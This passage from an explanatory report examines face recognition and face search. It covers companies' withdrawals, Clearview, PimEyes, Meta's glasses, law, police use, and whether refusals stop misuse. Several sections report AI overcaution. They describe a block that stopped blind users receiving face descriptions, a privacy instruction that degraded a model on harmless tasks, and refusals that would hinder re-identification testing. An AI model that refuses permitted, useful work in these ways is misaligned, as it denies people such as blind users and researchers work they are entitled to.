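| Google | 2011 | Releasing face recognition it had built | Worry about combining it with phone tracking |
| IBM | June 2020 | Selling general-purpose face recognition | Mass surveillance and racial profiling |
| Amazon | June 2020 | Police use of its Rekognition software | Time for Congress to pass rules |
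| Microsoft | June 2020 | Sales to US police departments | No national law to protect human rights |
| Facebook | November 2021 | Recognising people in users' photos | Public concern and unclear rules |
| Microsoft | June 2022 | Open access to its face service; customers must now apply | Closer checks on how customers use it |

The three announcements of June 2020 came within four days, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon promised a one-year pause and later extended it indefinitely.

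None of these decisions took a tool away from stalkers. Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook had experimented with face recognition, but according to Understanding AI, none of them had built anything like Clearview. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft sold software that compares faces with a gallery the customer supplies, such as a sheriff's own mugshots. A police department that lost the software still had the mugshots and could buy a replacement from specialists such as NEC or Idemia, which do very well in NIST's tests.

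Facebook's decision mattered more because Facebook had a gallery of named faces. It deleted more than a billion face templates, the stored embeddings that let it suggest names for people in photographs. People had mostly supplied their names themselves, which gave Facebook a set of labels that neither Clearview nor PimEyes can match. The feature had only suggested people to their friends, but Facebook could have used the gallery in a later product, a hacker could have stolen it, or a government could have demanded it.

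The deletion was arguably a response to legal pressure. Two years before it, in a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the company had agreed to get people's express consent before scanning their faces (Gizmodo, 2026). It had also settled an Illinois lawsuit over the same feature for $650 million. The company, now called Meta, kept its expertise. In October 2024 it announced that it would use face recognition again, to detect fraudulent advertisements that show celebrities and to help people recover locked accounts.

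The companies also withheld much less than their announcements suggest. Facebook's researchers published DeepFace, their method for recognising faces, in 2014. Google's researchers published FaceNet a year later, and the company kept back only the product. Hoan Ton-That, who began building Clearview around 2017, admitted that he was no expert and could not have worked it all out himself, so he relied on published research. "There was a lot of stuff we could mine," he said, as Understanding AI reports.

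### How Clearview and PimEyes filled the gap

Clearview's gallery of images copied from social networks and other websites has more than doubled since 2023, to a claimed 70 billion, according to a report on immigration enforcement summarised by Biometric Update. That is about nine images for every person alive, though some people appear in hundreds and many in none.

Before Clearview became a police tool, the company gave access to investors and their friends, the New York Times reported in March 2020. One of them, the billionaire owner of a grocery chain, saw his daughter in a restaurant with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter photograph the man, uploaded the picture, and learned within seconds that the man was a venture capitalist from San Francisco. A client list leaked to BuzzFeed News the same year included more than 2,200 organisations, some of them large retailers. The 2022 settlement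 mentioned earlier ended most private access, including this kind of personal use.

People can use PimEyes, a face search engine that began in Poland in 2017. It crawls news sites, company pages, blogs and pornography sites, and its owner says it leaves out social networks. In October 2023 the owner told The New York Times that the database held nearly three billion faces and that users ran about 118,000 searches a day. The company's rules allow people to search only for themselves, but it doesn't check whose face they upload.

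PimEyes has placed some limits on its own service. It blocked users in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that governments would use it against protesters. It also began to block searches for children's faces, after banning more than 200 accounts over such searches. Those bans are evidence that misuse was happening and that PimEyes could detect some of it, but not of how much it missed. Software that estimates ages can help block searches for children, but it can't tell whether a photograph of an adult woman shows the user or a stranger.

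Venmo closed its public feed in 2021, and many other websites tightened their defences against scraping. Understanding AI concludes that a company starting today would struggle to collect as many pictures as Clearview did. The websites' restrictions may do more to limit the number of face search engines than any decision by an AI developer, but they came too late to affect the pictures Clearview already had.

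### Recorded misuse

There are no official statistics on how often people use face search to stalk or harass someone. Police rarely record how an offender found the victim, and the victim may never find out. Most known cases come from journalists, who tend to hear about the unusual ones. Apart from the cases described earlier, which involved 4chan users and pornographic performers, the clearest is from Russia. In 2016, users of an anonymous message board ran pictures of sex workers and pornographic actresses through FindFace, a public app that searched the social network VKontakte. They sent what they found to the women's relatives and friends.

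I-XRAY harmed nobody, but it is better evidence about feasibility than most real cases because the students who built it described their method. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes how they also tested some of the results in person, by approaching strangers and confirming the details in conversation without revealing their source. The glasses cost around $250. The students published no count of successes and failures, so the demonstration doesn't show how often someone else with the same equipment would succeed.

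Restricting a gallery to the police doesn't prevent all personal misuse. In 2025, an audit by the police department in Evansville, Indiana, found that one of its officers had used Clearview for personal searches, and he resigned. The department caught this because Clearview logs each officer's searches and lets supervisors read the logs. Nobody outside PimEyes can audit its customers' searches in this way.

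A wrong match can be as harmful as a right one. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts in Louisiana after a Clearview search matched him to a picture of the thief. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after a face recognition match.

In these arrests, the software typically searches a large gallery and returns someone who looks like the suspect, as it is designed to do. A detective then shows this person's photograph to a witness, who picks it out. The witness's choice seems to confirm the match, but both rest on the same resemblance. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in this way, the city agreed in a 2024 settlement that officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a face match followed directly by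 a photo line-up.

### NameTag

Adding face search to Meta's smart glasses could change who uses it, because people buy the glasses for other reasons. Collins notes that EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025.

In February 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal Meta memo about adding face recognition to its smart glasses. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) says engineers had considered two versions, one that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another with a wider reach. The memo proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other matters. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes Meta's reply: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not."

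The plan quickly drew objections. In March, three US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask for details (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). At the end of that month, EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, joined 63 other organisations in a letter opposing the plan. But WIRED reported on June 4 that Meta had been adding the software to the glasses' companion app since January, so much of it was already on people's phones.

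According to Constantin, WIRED found that the app used one model to detect faces, a second to crop them, and a third to turn them into embeddings. The app would compare the embeddings with a database on the wearer's phone and show an alert if it recognised someone. It was also set up to crop and store faces that it didn't recognise.

EFF, a digital rights group, analysed the app and confirmed that it contained the code. Each embedding consisted of 2,048 numbers. A researcher then ran a simple test, connecting a phone to a computer and adding a face to the database by hand. The glasses detected that face when it came into view, although ordinary users could not switch the system on.

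Meta's statements are hard to reconcile with this. Its spokesman Andy Stone declined to explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting dishonest. Meta removed nearly all of the code on June 5 and did not tell WIRED why. Three days after the removal, Stone described the feature as purely exploratory.

Meta's most specific assurance, which Futurism quotes, was that "we are not building a central face database". That may be true, but it is not very reassuring. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* cites WIRED's finding that the database on each phone was set up to receive updates from Meta. The company could therefore add faces to the databases on millions of phones without offering a central one.

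The danger depends heavily on whose faces those galleries would contain. If a phone held only the wearer's own contacts, the man in the bar could not use it to name a woman he had never met, but he could still use it against a colleague or a former partner. Storing unrecognised faces might create another risk, since the software could show a wearer that he had passed the same woman on three Tuesdays, even if it could not name her. WIRED asked how long the app would keep these pictures and whether they would ever reach Meta's servers, and got no answer.

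In July, Bosworth said that Meta was still exploring face identification for blind people and people with memory problems, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*. In September, two parents and their children in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action accusing Meta of illegally using children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram to develop its face recognition software. Meta says the suit has no merit.

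The episode is weak evidence that companies will limit face recognition on their own, and somewhat better evidence that they will do so when outsiders expose what they are building. The code stayed in the app throughout the months of letters and disappeared a day after outsiders published proof of it. They could get that proof because the matching ran on the phone. If Meta had run it on its own servers, analysing the app would have revealed much less. The EFF pointed out in a second post that deleting the code does not commit Meta to keeping it out, and Meta would not tell WIRED whether the feature would return.

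### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The banned practice closely matches Clearview's method. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the ban is aimed at those who build the databases, and someone who pays to search an existing one does not clearly break it.

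A separate rule in the Act bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use normally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, so police may still be able to identify protesters the next day.

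European regulators had already punished Clearview under the older data protection law, the GDPR:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022–2023 | €25.2 million, including €5.2 million for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

These fines come to €95.7 million. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria and said that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines. The company has no office in Europe and no assets there to seize. Britain separately fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine the next year, but a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025.

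The reporter Kashmir Hill told Understanding AI that Europe "basically kicked Clearview out". She was right about sales there, since police can hardly buy from a company their own regulators have banned. But Clearview can still collect Europeans' faces and sell searches to customers elsewhere, so the ban does little to protect a French dissident if the people looking for her are in another country.

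Illinois has had more success with a much older law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. A company that negligently scanned a million users without consent could owe them a billion dollars. MLex lists Meta, Google, TikTok and Clearview among the companies that have paid to settle such cases. Texas has a similar law that only the state can enforce, and Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle a case there.

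To deter a company, a penalty has to exceed what the company can earn, and the company has to be able to pay it. Clearview could not afford a large cash settlement, so in March 2025 a judge approved a deal that gave the people in its gallery a 23% stake in the company, which lawyers valued at about $52 million. The people whose privacy the law was meant to protect will now receive more if Clearview grows.

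Clearview's earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union also has limits. It barred state and local police from using Clearview only in Illinois, and only for five years, ending in 2027. It never covered federal agencies, as Biometric Update points out, and they have become some of Clearview's most important customers.

The Illinois law applies to collecting face scans, whether or not anyone uses them to identify people. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to end a suit against Meta over face filters in its Messenger apps (Law360, *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A filter that adds cat ears has to locate the eyes and mouth but doesn't have to identify the person. A law aimed more directly at stalking would restrict identification and allow such filters.

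A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article suggests drawing that line according to who supplies the gallery, the set of pictures an app matches faces against. An app could use pictures supplied by the user, such as a family album, but not pictures supplied by the app, unless the police have a warrant. This would permit photo albums that sort themselves and forbid PimEyes. NameTag would be a borderline case, since the gallery would be on the user's phone but Meta could update it. The rule would also miss a stalker who collects pictures of a target's friends himself, so the reader suggests capping the number of people an app can recognise.

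Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that lawmakers should use existing laws against misuse and pass a general federal privacy law instead of placing special restrictions on the technology. This argument has some force because stalking is already a crime. But a prosecution comes after the harm, and it requires the victim to know who found her. Face search makes that less likely because a stalker can identify her without asking anyone who she is.

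Other governments are moving from warnings to limits on wearable cameras, according to Kimery's *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026). Norway is considering limits on face recognition in public places, according to Business Today's *Norway plans tighter rules for camera-enabled Meta smart glasses* (2026). Other measures concern recording more than identification. Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) reports that Germany's consumer federation, which announced legal action against Meta in November, objects that the glasses can film people unnoticed. A brighter recording light might satisfy that complaint, but it would not stop someone from identifying a person in a photograph taken with a phone.

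### Police and immigration agents

The US government has greatly expanded its use of face recognition while private users have faced restrictions. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that lets them photograph a person in the street and search for a match. The app draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

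404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people can't decline a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. In Chicago, border agents used the app on minors without asking for consent, according to the report that Biometric Update summarises.

ICE has also bought access to Clearview under a contract worth up to $9.2 million, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has one for $225,000. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that CBP began offering a face recognition app to state and local police in November 2025. Police who can't afford their own system, or whose city forbids one, may therefore be able to use the federal government's.

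The size of the gallery is a reason for caution about the results. Suppose agents use a threshold that limits false alarms to three in a thousand searches of 12 million faces. By the formula given earlier, using the same threshold with 1.2 billion faces would return a false match in about 26% of searches for someone who isn't in the gallery. The real rate may be much lower, since many of the images show the same people and the government can choose a stricter threshold. But a stricter threshold would miss more true matches, especially in hurried pictures taken on a street.

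*ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), by Ban the Cams, a group that campaigns against such systems, argues that the app produces leads for an agent to check, while the government presents it as a way to establish identity. The most recent known policy of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, barred agents from using a match as the "sole basis" for enforcement. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) accuses ICE of treating the app's answer as definitive anyway.

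The withdrawals of 2020 did not visibly slow this down. NEC developed Mobile Fortify, and the government already had the pictures. City bans have had more effect, but police have found ways around some of them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin, Texas, which had banned face recognition, had obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private camera network, despite a city rule that limited them to searches for specific suspects. Thirteen searches in several years is very few for a large city, so the Austin ban probably prevented many more searches than it shifted to another department.

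### Whether misusers simply switch tools

People who doubt the value of withholding usually argue that a determined person will find another way. As applied to a man who wants to identify a woman from her photograph, the argument has four premises:

1. Another tool that can identify her exists.
2. He knows about it, or would find it.
3. He can afford it and is willing to use it.
4. It works as well on her as the tool that refused him.

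The argument's four premises are uncertain, though they are often treated as certain, and the share of misusers who successfully switch tools is the product of their probabilities. In an invented example, a chatbot refuses 1,000 men, another tool exists for all of them, half of them find it, 90% of those are willing to pay, and it works for 60% of those who pay. Then 1,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 270 of them succeed, and the refusal stops the other 730. If 90% find the tool instead of half, 486 succeed. Withholding can therefore prevent a good deal of harm even when each premise is more likely true than not, but its value falls quickly as the alternatives become better known.

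Face search engines are available now, but they were not always. Google withheld its system in 2011, and Clearview and PimEyes appeared around 2017. Restraint may explain some of that six-year gap, but not all of it, because face recognition in 2011 was probably too inaccurate for a good search engine. In Russia, FindFace's closure to the public in September 2018 interrupted public face searches of VKontakte pictures for about five months. By February 2019, an unrelated site called SearchFace was offering nearly the same search, and it came back under another name after VKontakte objected.

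**Knowledge.** Much less is known about this premise. PimEyes handles 118,000 searches a day, or about 3.5 million a month, and many are presumably by people checking their own pictures. If each of the seven million pairs of Meta glasses sold in 2025 were used to identify one stranger every two months, the total would also be about 3.5 million a month. Most people who could search for strangers on PimEyes evidently don't. Some have never heard of it and others don't want to, but the search figures don't measure how many are in each group. An AI agent could weaken whatever protection this lack of knowledge provides, because a user who asks it to find someone may not need to know which search engines exist.

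The price of identifying a stranger will stop few adults, though a teenager without a bank card might give up. A PimEyes subscription costs less than many people spend on a phone contract, and a photograph taken with a phone is good enough to search with. Hidden cameras have also become cheap. *Smart glasses are going mainstream* (Weatherall and Stilinovic, 2026) reports that the Australian shop Kmart quickly sold out of camera glasses priced at A$89. Android Authority (2026) mentions people who disable the recording light on Meta's glasses. Paying for a search service also leaves a record that identifies the customer, which may worry someone who knows that what they are doing is wrong.

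Whether people can get equally good results elsewhere depends on which tool is withheld. A chatbot without a gallery of faces to search can rarely name a private person from memory, as the experiments with CLIP suggest, so PimEyes already works better than the chatbot would if it didn't refuse. The argument that people will just switch tools is therefore strong for chatbots, but it is much weaker for Meta, whose users have given it their names and many pictures of their faces. PimEyes leaves out social networks, returns pictures that someone still has to follow up, and fails if the person has never appeared on an open web page. A search of everyone on Instagram would find many people whom no public tool can find now. When Meta remarks that its competitors offer such products, it overlooks the main difference, which is the gallery each product searches.

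All four premises almost certainly hold for governments. ICE had the gallery, the budget and a choice of suppliers, so any one American company that refused to supply it could have raised its costs only a little at most.

### Whether friction stops casual misusers

The usual reply to the substitution argument is that many people who would misuse a tool wouldn't go to much trouble to do so. The father in the restaurant was briefly curious and had an app on his phone. If he had needed to open an account, pay for it and sort through a page of results, he might have asked his daughter instead. Hartzog and Selinger's argument about obscurity implies that this kind of added effort would deter casual users.

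The reply is plausible, but casual misusers may not do most of the harm. A man who has followed his former partner for months will spend $30 and an evening without hesitation. If friction stops nine in ten of the curious but only one in ten of the obsessed, it reduces the number of searches much more than the number of women in danger. On the other hand, some people become dangerous only after an easy first success. The man in the bar may have no plan to visit a stranger's workplace until he learns from his phone where it is.

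PimEyes already has some of the data that could show whether people who lose access to one face recognition tool switch to another. If they switch readily, new subscriptions should jump whenever a rival closes or a popular chatbot starts refusing to identify people, but if the extra effort stops most of them, the number should hardly change. An outside researcher could compare the dates of new subscriptions with the dates of those events without seeing anyone's photographs.

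A feature like NameTag could also provide the missing control group. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters in Illinois and Texas because of those states' biometric laws, while people elsewhere kept them. If Meta released face recognition everywhere except those two states, researchers could compare reports of stalking and harassment there with reports in other states, before and after the release. Police would first have to start asking victims how the offender had found them. There might still be too few cases to detect anything but a large effect.

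A controlled experiment would be quicker. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to be searched for, then give ordinary people an hour to find each volunteer's name from a photograph. Half the searchers would have an assistant that helps, and half would have one that refuses. The researchers would record how many in the second group looked for another tool, how long they took, and how many identified the right person. Offering some searchers a larger reward would show how quickly the effect of a refusal fades as people care more about the answer.

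## The legitimate uses that are lost

If a model won't identify faces because a stalker might be asking, it also won't tell a blind man which colleague has just sat down beside him. Most evidence of these losses comes from small pilots, interviews and single cases. It can establish that people have good reasons to identify others, but seldom how many people have them or how much an AI system would help.

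### Blind and low-vision people

The best-documented loss involves Be My Eyes, an app that lets blind people show sighted volunteers what is in front of their phone. In March 2023 it began testing Be My AI, which uses GPT-4 with image input to describe photographs. According to OpenAI, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried it until early August. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 and requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

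Testers repeatedly asked for physical descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, but not for names. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) likewise requests "basic facial and human descriptions" and leaves identification aside because of its legal complications. The pilot is therefore good evidence that blind people want AI to describe faces, but weak evidence that they want it to name people. OpenAI mentions "many impassioned comments" but gives no count, and people who volunteer to test a description app probably value descriptions more than most.

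Attempts to stop AI from identifying people also stopped it from describing them. In July 2023, ID Tech's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported that OpenAI let the model identify only public figures. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester who had called the tool extraordinary, was disappointed that it no longer told him about people's faces. David Redmond, a blind user, recounts that in September the Be My Eyes app stopped processing any picture with a face in it. Some users had only recently heard their own children described for the first time. The descriptions came back the next day, after furious arguments in Facebook groups and a statement from Be My Eyes.

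Much of this loss was avoidable, because telling a mother that her son is smiling doesn't identify him to anyone. But the concern behind the block was real. Redmond says the app had once given him someone's name when he hadn't asked for it.

OpenAI compromised by letting the app describe faces without naming anyone. It said it hoped "someday" to let blind people identify others as sighted people do. Sighted people recognise their acquaintances and some celebrities but not strangers, which suggests that equal access doesn't require a database of everyone's faces.

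Descriptions also have problems. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) interviewed users of the app, and eight of the nine who discussed how it described others had run into difficulties, mainly over gender and age. In one case the app missed a ponytail and got the person's gender wrong. Another participant was pleased to learn that a friend was East Asian, which a model with a perfect PRISM score would not have mentioned.

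There is little direct evidence on how useful it is for software to tell people who is nearby. In *Impacts of impaired face perception on social interactions and quality of life*, a study of people with macular degeneration, which damages central vision, 71% of patients said in interviews that they would be willing to use software that speaks the names of people nearby. Their answers don't show that they would actually use it, and the study notes that a spoken name could make it harder to hear the person approaching.

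*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports on a much larger survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. Of the blind and low-vision respondents, 79% used AI descriptions. Most of these users had AI read text (93%) or describe photographs (78%). The report doesn't list naming people as a use, so it is unclear how many would want it. The results do suggest that wrong names could cause harm. An error in a description had hurt 21% of the blind and low-vision users, compared with about 9% of sighted users, who can more easily check what the software tells them.

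Some assistive products name people, but only those the user has added. In a tutorial for Lighthouse Guild, an American organisation for people with vision loss, James Fala demonstrates Microsoft's app Seeing AI, which learns a face from three photographs and then speaks that person's name. For anyone else, it estimates the person's age and describes their hair and expression. Blind people can also ask someone they trust. In March 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that blind people wearing Meta's glasses could call groups of trusted friends and relatives by voice. These helpers see the room through the glasses and can name anyone they know.

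Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, warns against using accessibility needs to justify general face search. Meta's memo on NameTag proposed introducing the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind, and one version would have identified anyone with a public account. The American Foundation for the Blind has called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

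### Face blindness and memory loss

People with developmental prosopagnosia, or face blindness, see normally but have lifelong difficulty recognising faces. Common estimates put them at 1% to 4% of the population. *This condition impacts every aspect of my life* (Lowes, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 British adults with face blindness. About a third could not reliably recognise their immediate family out of context. Almost two-thirds could recognise fewer than ten familiar faces, and the most common answer was none. One woman failed to recognise her husband of 20 years when he surprised her at an airport.

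All 29 participants had earlier contacted researchers about their difficulties, and they are not presented as a representative sample. People with milder problems may be missing. The survey also didn't test any technology. The aids that participants praised were simple, such as a colleague who gives his name every time they meet, or an administrator who emails a seating plan. Others can refuse to provide such help, though. One participant asked for name badges at meetings, but nobody else was keen.

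Face recognition software could help without relying on colleagues' goodwill, but a trial with people who have memory loss suggests that it is difficult to fill the gallery of faces the software can recognize. McCarron, Zmora and Gaugler (2019), in *A Web-Based Mobile App With a Smartwatch to Support Social Engagement*, randomly assigned 20 people to use a face recognition app and 28 to continue their usual care. The app users wore a phone around the neck. When its camera detected someone in the gallery, a watch vibrated and showed the person's name and relationship to the user.

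After six months, the app had made no significant difference to quality of life or satisfaction with social contact. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the equipment was clumsy, so the result may not apply to lightweight glasses. The interviews are more informative. Families felt awkward asking people to pose from several angles. They therefore mostly added close friends and relatives, whom the person with memory loss could still recognise, and left out the acquaintances whose names would have helped.

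False matches should be far easier to limit in a small gallery than among millions of mugshots, but a family gallery contains many people who look alike. This app could hold at most 1,000 people, so a false-match rate of one in 330,000 per comparison would limit false alarms to three per thousand searches. However, the app confused one woman's son with her son-in-law, both of whom were bald and bearded.

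High accuracy doesn't prove that such a product helps. *Innovative technological resources for Alzheimer's disease care management*, a 2026 review, lists a pair of glasses that recognised faces with 99.48% accuracy but had not been tested with patients.

### Reporters and human rights investigators

In 2018 the BBC's Africa Eye team investigated a video of soldiers shooting two women and two young children, which Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake. The reporters matched a mountain ridge in the background to a place in northern Cameroon, used buildings and shadows to work out when the killings took place, and identified three of the soldiers by name, partly through social media. A military court convicted five soldiers in 2020.

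The reporters didn't need an AI model, but a model could now do some of the same work much faster. A rule against naming faces would have hindered this investigation only slightly, but one against locating photographs or connecting facts about a person would have blocked most of it.

When a face is the only clue, a specialist search engine works better than a chatbot. In 2023, a German podcast asked Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat to look for Daniela Klette, a suspected former member of the militant Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about 30 years. Within about half an hour, he found pictures of a woman at a Berlin capoeira club using PimEyes, a face search engine. The reporters visited the club but couldn't find her. Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024 and credited a tip from the public.

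The case shows that face search can find someone who has evaded the police for decades. The same ability is dangerous because it could help a violent husband find a wife who is hiding from him, for example through photos from her sports club. One successful search also doesn't show how often reporters get a useful match, and those who get a wrong one have little reason to publish the story.

### Missing people, trafficking victims and the dead

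In 2019 WIRED described how a police officer in California took a missing girl's picture from a social media post and entered it into Spotlight, a tool made by the child-protection charity Thorn. The tool found online sex advertisements showing her, which led to her rescue. Here, too, the search depended on the specialist tool's gallery, in this case of advertisements. That gallery also includes adults who sell sex by choice, some of whom have good reason to fear the police.

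Accounts of such rescues usually come from the tool's makers or users, and they rarely count the searches that led nowhere. A trial in Delhi shows why those counts matter. In 2018, police there compared pictures of about 45,000 children in care homes with records of missing children, and reported nearly 3,000 matches in four days. The following year, India's ministry for women and children told a court that the system was less than 1% accurate and couldn't distinguish boys from girls. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless many of the matches were wrong or the ministry measured accuracy differently. The Indian Express reported that Delhi's police had acquired the software to find missing children, but by the end of 2019 were also using it to screen crowds at political events.

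The best-known case of identifying the dead from their faces comes from the war in Ukraine. Clearview gave Ukraine free access to its search engine in March 2022. The Washington Post reported that in the first 50 days of the invasion, Ukrainian officials ran more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers, and that volunteers used the results to notify the families of 582 dead men. Some families received photographs of the body. Families may want to know what happened to their relatives, but such messages can also serve as psychological warfare. After a wrong match, volunteers would tell a family that a living man was dead.

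The figures don't show how many of the identifications were right. Injury and decay change a face, so Interpol's guidance on identifying disaster victims relies mainly on fingerprints, teeth and DNA. A face match can suggest which family to contact for a DNA sample. A forensic service with its own gallery of photos can do that, so a chatbot that names faces would add little.

### Old photographs and one's own image

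Researchers at Virginia Tech launched Civil War Photo Sleuth in 2018 to identify soldiers in portraits from the American Civil War. The software compares an unknown face with named portraits and uses details of the uniform to narrow the candidates, and the user makes the final decision. The site was built on Microsoft's face recognition service, and Microsoft has restricted access to that service since 2022. The soldiers died long ago, so the main danger is that a wrong name spreads from one archive to another. Identifying people in pictures of a 1980s protest is more sensitive because many of them are still alive.

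Some people use face search to find images of themselves. In 2022 CNN reported on an American software engineer who uploaded her picture to PimEyes and discovered explicit images from a traumatic episode when she was 19. Without face search, she might never have known they were online and could not have asked for their removal.

StopNCII, a service for victims of intimate image abuse, meets part of this need without identifying anyone. The victim's device computes a digital fingerprint of a picture, and participating companies use the fingerprint to look for copies. The victim must already have the picture, though, so the engineer couldn't have made the discovery this way.

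A face search engine could serve her by checking that each user is searching for their own face. It could compare a live video of the user with the uploaded picture. This would stop the man in the bar, although an abuser could force his partner to sit in front of the camera, and twins could search for each other. YouTube similarly requires an identity document and a short video from creators who want to find AI-generated imitations of themselves.

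### Privacy research

The only convincing way to find out whether a dataset is anonymous is to try to identify the people in it. Sweeney's work on medical records and the Netflix study both did this. In 2016, researchers at the University of Melbourne found they could decrypt doctors' identification numbers in published Australian medical billing data, which covered about a tenth of the population. The government withdrew the data, and the researchers later showed that patients could be identified too. If nobody had tested the data, the records would have stayed online, where less scrupulous people could have exploited them.

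Language models make such tests more necessary because they can find connections that older methods miss. A hospital that wants to release doctors' notes needs to know what an AI agent could infer from them. If the agent refuses to try, the hospital may mistake the refusal for evidence that the notes are safe. A privacy instruction can also make a model worse at ordinary analysis. In InferLink, GPT-5 lost ten points on harmless tasks when given one.

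Researchers can switch to open-weight models, two of which were among the best in Wen and Li's tests. This limits the loss, but the results might understate what an attacker could do with a stronger closed model after bypassing its safeguards. Researchers can also use invented people, which lets them check every answer but doesn't show how much information about real patients is available elsewhere.

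British law offers a model for handling this conflict. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to re-identify people in anonymised data without permission, but provides a defence for testing whether the anonymisation works. The tester must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, must not intend to cause harm or distress, and must report the result promptly, within 72 hours if feasible. A chatbot can't check most of this from one request, but an AI company could check some of it before granting a research account access.

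### Designs that keep some of the uses

Developers don't have to choose between naming everybody and naming nobody. Four partial designs would serve different people:

| Design | Blind person among colleagues | Reporter investigating a soldier | Researcher testing a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names public figures only | No | Rarely | No |
| Gallery of people who consented | If the colleagues enrol | No | Only with volunteers |
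| User's contacts, stored on the device | Mostly | No | No |
| Vetted access for professionals | No | If the reporter qualifies | Yes |

A system that names only public figures needs a list of them, and that list can grow very long. According to ID Tech, GPT-4 could name some people in July 2023, such as those with Wikipedia pages. Microsoft has advertised a video-indexing service that recognises about a million "celebrity" faces, which must include many people few would recognise in the street.

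A private person in the news is a hard case for this design. Suppose someone films a passenger shouting at a flight attendant, and hundreds of websites publish her name within a week. If the list depends on the number of web pages that mention someone, the system will start naming her just when the most strangers are angry with her. A list that people review by hand could leave her out, but would be slow to add a new minister. Neither list would help an abuser unless his victim was famous.

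A gallery of people who consented protects the passenger much better, since she never enrolled, but it is hard to make sure that consent is real. Seeing AI needs three close-up pictures in good light, which are hard to take of a stranger without her noticing. Families in the memory-loss trial suggested uploading existing photographs instead. That would make enrolment far easier but remove this rough check on consent, because anyone can upload a stranger's holiday pictures.

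People may also change their minds after consenting. A woman who let her husband enrol her face may want to withdraw her consent after she leaves him, but she may have no way to do that if the gallery is on his phone. The app could ask each person to renew their consent from their own phone every few months, although this would burden users who have trouble with technology.

Storing contacts on the device suits what many blind people say they want. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would prefer AI to a human for reading sensitive information if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users would if it shared them with a technology company. The question was about documents, but the same worry probably applies to pictures of friends. Local storage also prevents the company from monitoring how people use the gallery.

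An abuser who has the victim among his contacts is the hardest case for this design. He already knows her name, but he can still use recognition to learn where she is and whom she sees. Blink's *AI Feature*, a support page for a home security camera, describes alerts such as "Chris at Front Door" for friends, family and frequent visitors. A controlling husband could use them to track his wife's movements and her guests. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 75 groups, including domestic violence organisations, warned that Meta's planned feature would endanger abuse survivors.

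He could also run the search in reverse. With one picture of his former partner, he could check thousands of dating profiles until the software found her face under another name. To prevent this, the app could accept only live camera images, name people only on request, and keep no history. Those limits would make the app less convenient for a blind user, since automatic alerts are more useful in a busy room, but its basic function would still work. They would also rule out searchable photo albums. Microsoft's *Group photos by people in OneDrive* describes such a feature, which groups a user's pictures by face and shows the groups only to that user. Such an album is less risky if it accepts only a few pictures at a time and doesn't search the web.

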